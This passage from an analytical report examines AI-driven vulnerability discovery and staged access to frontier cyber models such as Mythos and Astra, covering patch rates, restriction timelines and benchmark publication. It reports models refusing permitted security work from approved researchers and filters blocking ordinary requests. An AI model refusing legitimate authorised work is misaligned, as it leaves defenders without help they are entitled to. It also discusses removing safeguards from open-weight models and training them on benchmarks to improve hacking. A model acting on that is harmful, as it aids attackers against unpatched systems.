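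The evidence on fixing vulnerabilities is less encouraging for defenders. Partners in Project Glasswing reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, more than 33,000 of critical or high severity. Todd notes that the total comes from a survey of only some partners, and that fewer than half of those surveyed disclosed how many vulnerabilities they had patched. Cisco estimated that about half of vulnerable PHP systems might never get the fix, which suggests that many people can remain exposed even after a patch is finished. To measure the benefit to defenders, researchers would need to know how many affected machines have each patch installed, and how soon it was installed.

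Attackers have so far exploited few of the flaws that AI finds. In its report on the first half of 2026, VulnCheck confirmed that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 AI-discovered flaws, or 1.3 percent, which is roughly the rate for vulnerabilities in general. Aviv Nahum, who runs a security company, told Todd that attackers choose flaws for reasons such as cost, access and value, not merely because the flaws exist. The low rate is weak evidence that defenders are winning, because VulnCheck's list contains only disclosed flaws, and an attacker who finds a zero-day with AI keeps it secret for as long as possible. Counts of exploited zero-days from 2026 onwards, and the time from a patch to the first successful break-in, would be more informative.

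Whether attackers or defenders gain more probably depends on the kind of software. Defenders are in the best position with a self-updating browser whose maker scans every version. Attackers have the advantage with a device that has no owner willing to patch it, and better models will increase that advantage.

### The case for staged access

Staged access is meant to let defenders search for flaws before attackers do. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to give defenders time to fix flaws before models of similar ability became common or reached attackers. Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations* reports that, after the first group, 150 more organizations joined from more than fifteen countries and from sectors such as energy, water and health care.

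The alternative in early 2026 was to release the model to everyone without adequate protection. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* stated that neither the company nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for general release. Yet Fable 5 was already on the market by 12 June, when the export controls forced its suspension. This sequence is a reason to doubt how well a company can judge its own safeguards under commercial pressure, and to start by giving access to a small group.

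### Defenders left outside

Approval takes time, paperwork and staff that many defenders lack. To get Red Team Access, a small testing firm without an established accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and proof of recent work. It needs separate approval to use the model for clients. The print-shop chain has no security team, so it would depend on a firm like this. If its usual firm did not qualify, the chain would have to change firms or go without the model's help.

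Anthropic has answered part of this objection by letting individuals apply for Defense Access and by offering Mythos through other companies' security products. Open-source maintainers can apply too, though they need a paid plan and must prove their identity. Wider access also adds risk, because each approved user has an account that an attacker could steal.

Safeguards also interrupt legitimate work. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that the company's generally available models "block most cyber work". Models may also refuse permitted work from approved users, as Claude Opus 5 did with the *MobileCybench* researchers. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it intended in the long run.

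In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator thezvi defends Fable 5's over-cautious filters. He estimates that they fired on something like 5 percent of a user's ordinary requests, but points out that Anthropic would never have released the model to everyone without them. The realistic alternative was Opus, so the filters sent users back to a weaker model about 5 percent of the time instead of always. This is a good argument for people who write ordinary software, but not for penetration testers, because the filters block their main task.

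A further objection is that private companies decide who gets protection first. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and a rejected applicant's remedy is to reapply after seven days. The most sensitive tier also involves the US government, so access for a power company in another country may depend on how American officials view it. Choosing trusted partners under Executive Order 14409 raises the same problem, and there is even less public information about how officials and developers choose them.

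Published criteria partly address this objection, and Anthropic's are fairly detailed. Companies could also publish how many applicants they reject, broken down by the applicants' size and country, and let an independent party review disputed cases. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the rules favour large American firms.

### How long restriction can help

Restricting access to a model delays attackers only until they can get a similar one elsewhere. VPN Central's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations* reports Anthropic's forecast that models with the cyber abilities of Mythos Preview could become more common within 6 to 12 months. At least one competitor, OpenAI, got there sooner. It released Astra, which scored well above Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, less than five months after Project Glasswing began.

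Astra has safeguards, but users can remove any safeguards from an open-weight model. In AISI's mid-2026 tests, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched roughly four-month-old closed models on narrow cyber tasks and matched about seven-month-old ones on simulated networks.

If the same lags applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, an open-weight model would match it between August and November 2026. In late July, Kimi K3 was still well short of Mythos Preview, completing no exploits on ExploitBench. The lag may be longer for writing exploits than for narrow tasks, but the July result came too early to show whether it is.

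Cheaper models also narrow the gap. Opus 5.5 is a tier below Mythos, yet with its safeguards off it rediscovered over 80 percent of the published flaws in Anthropic's test. The differences are larger for exploits. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos 5.1 succeeded nearly twice as often as Opus 5. Restricting only the strongest model therefore hinders attackers more in writing exploits than in finding flaws. A skilled attacker could use a cheaper model to find a flaw and write the exploit themselves.

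The value of the delay depends on how many flaws defenders fix in the meantime. By early November, seven months after Project Glasswing began, maintainers had patched about an eighth of the open-source findings that Anthropic and its reviewers had reported. Many of the reports were recent, but a longer restriction would still have done little for projects with no one to write and review patches. Money and staff for maintainers may help these projects more than a few extra months of restriction.

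### Whether to publish benchmarks and results

Developers need test results to set thresholds, and defenders and governments need them to check those decisions. A public benchmark lets outsiders repeat a test, compare companies' models on the same terms and find faults in the scoring. It can also help defenders decide whether to switch on protections. *ExploitGym*, for example, showed that standard protections stopped most of the exploits.

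Attackers can learn from the same material. They can use the results to choose the best freely available model for each task, and they can reuse a working exploit against unpatched machines. A benchmark also supplies automatically marked practice problems, which someone with enough computing power could use to make an open-weight model better at hacking through reinforcement learning.

How much attackers gain depends on what the researchers release. A score alone helps them little, since they can try an open-weight model themselves. Task descriptions and marking programs help them more, and complete exploits or records of successful attacks help them the most. Material about flaws whose fixes came out last month is also more useful to attackers than material about flaws that everyone has had years to patch, although the newer flaws make a better test.

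Researchers have reduced the danger mostly by testing models on flaws that developers have already fixed, as *CyberGym*, *ExploitGym* and ExploitBench do. When tests turn up new flaws, researchers usually follow coordinated disclosure. For example, when OpenAI announced its results, it was reporting the two zero-days that Astra had used to the maintainers. These practices protect only people who install updates.

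Other evaluators publish results but keep the tasks private. AISI describes the size and general design of its ranges and reports success rates, times and costs, but doesn't release the networks. BB Arena does much the same with its 100 exercises. Private tasks are harder for developers to train on, so scores on them stay meaningful for longer. But outsiders have to trust the evaluator, and they can learn of a mistake, such as the setup error in Zero Energy, only if the evaluator reports it.

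OpenAI's handling of ExploitBench shows why evaluators are likely to need both public and private tests. Less than four months after the benchmark appeared, Astra had a perfect score, and OpenAI no longer trusted the public tasks enough to rely on them alone. OpenAI's replacement uses the same kind of target but newer flaws. If evaluators published each private set once most users had installed the fixes, other researchers could check the old results while the current tests stayed secret.
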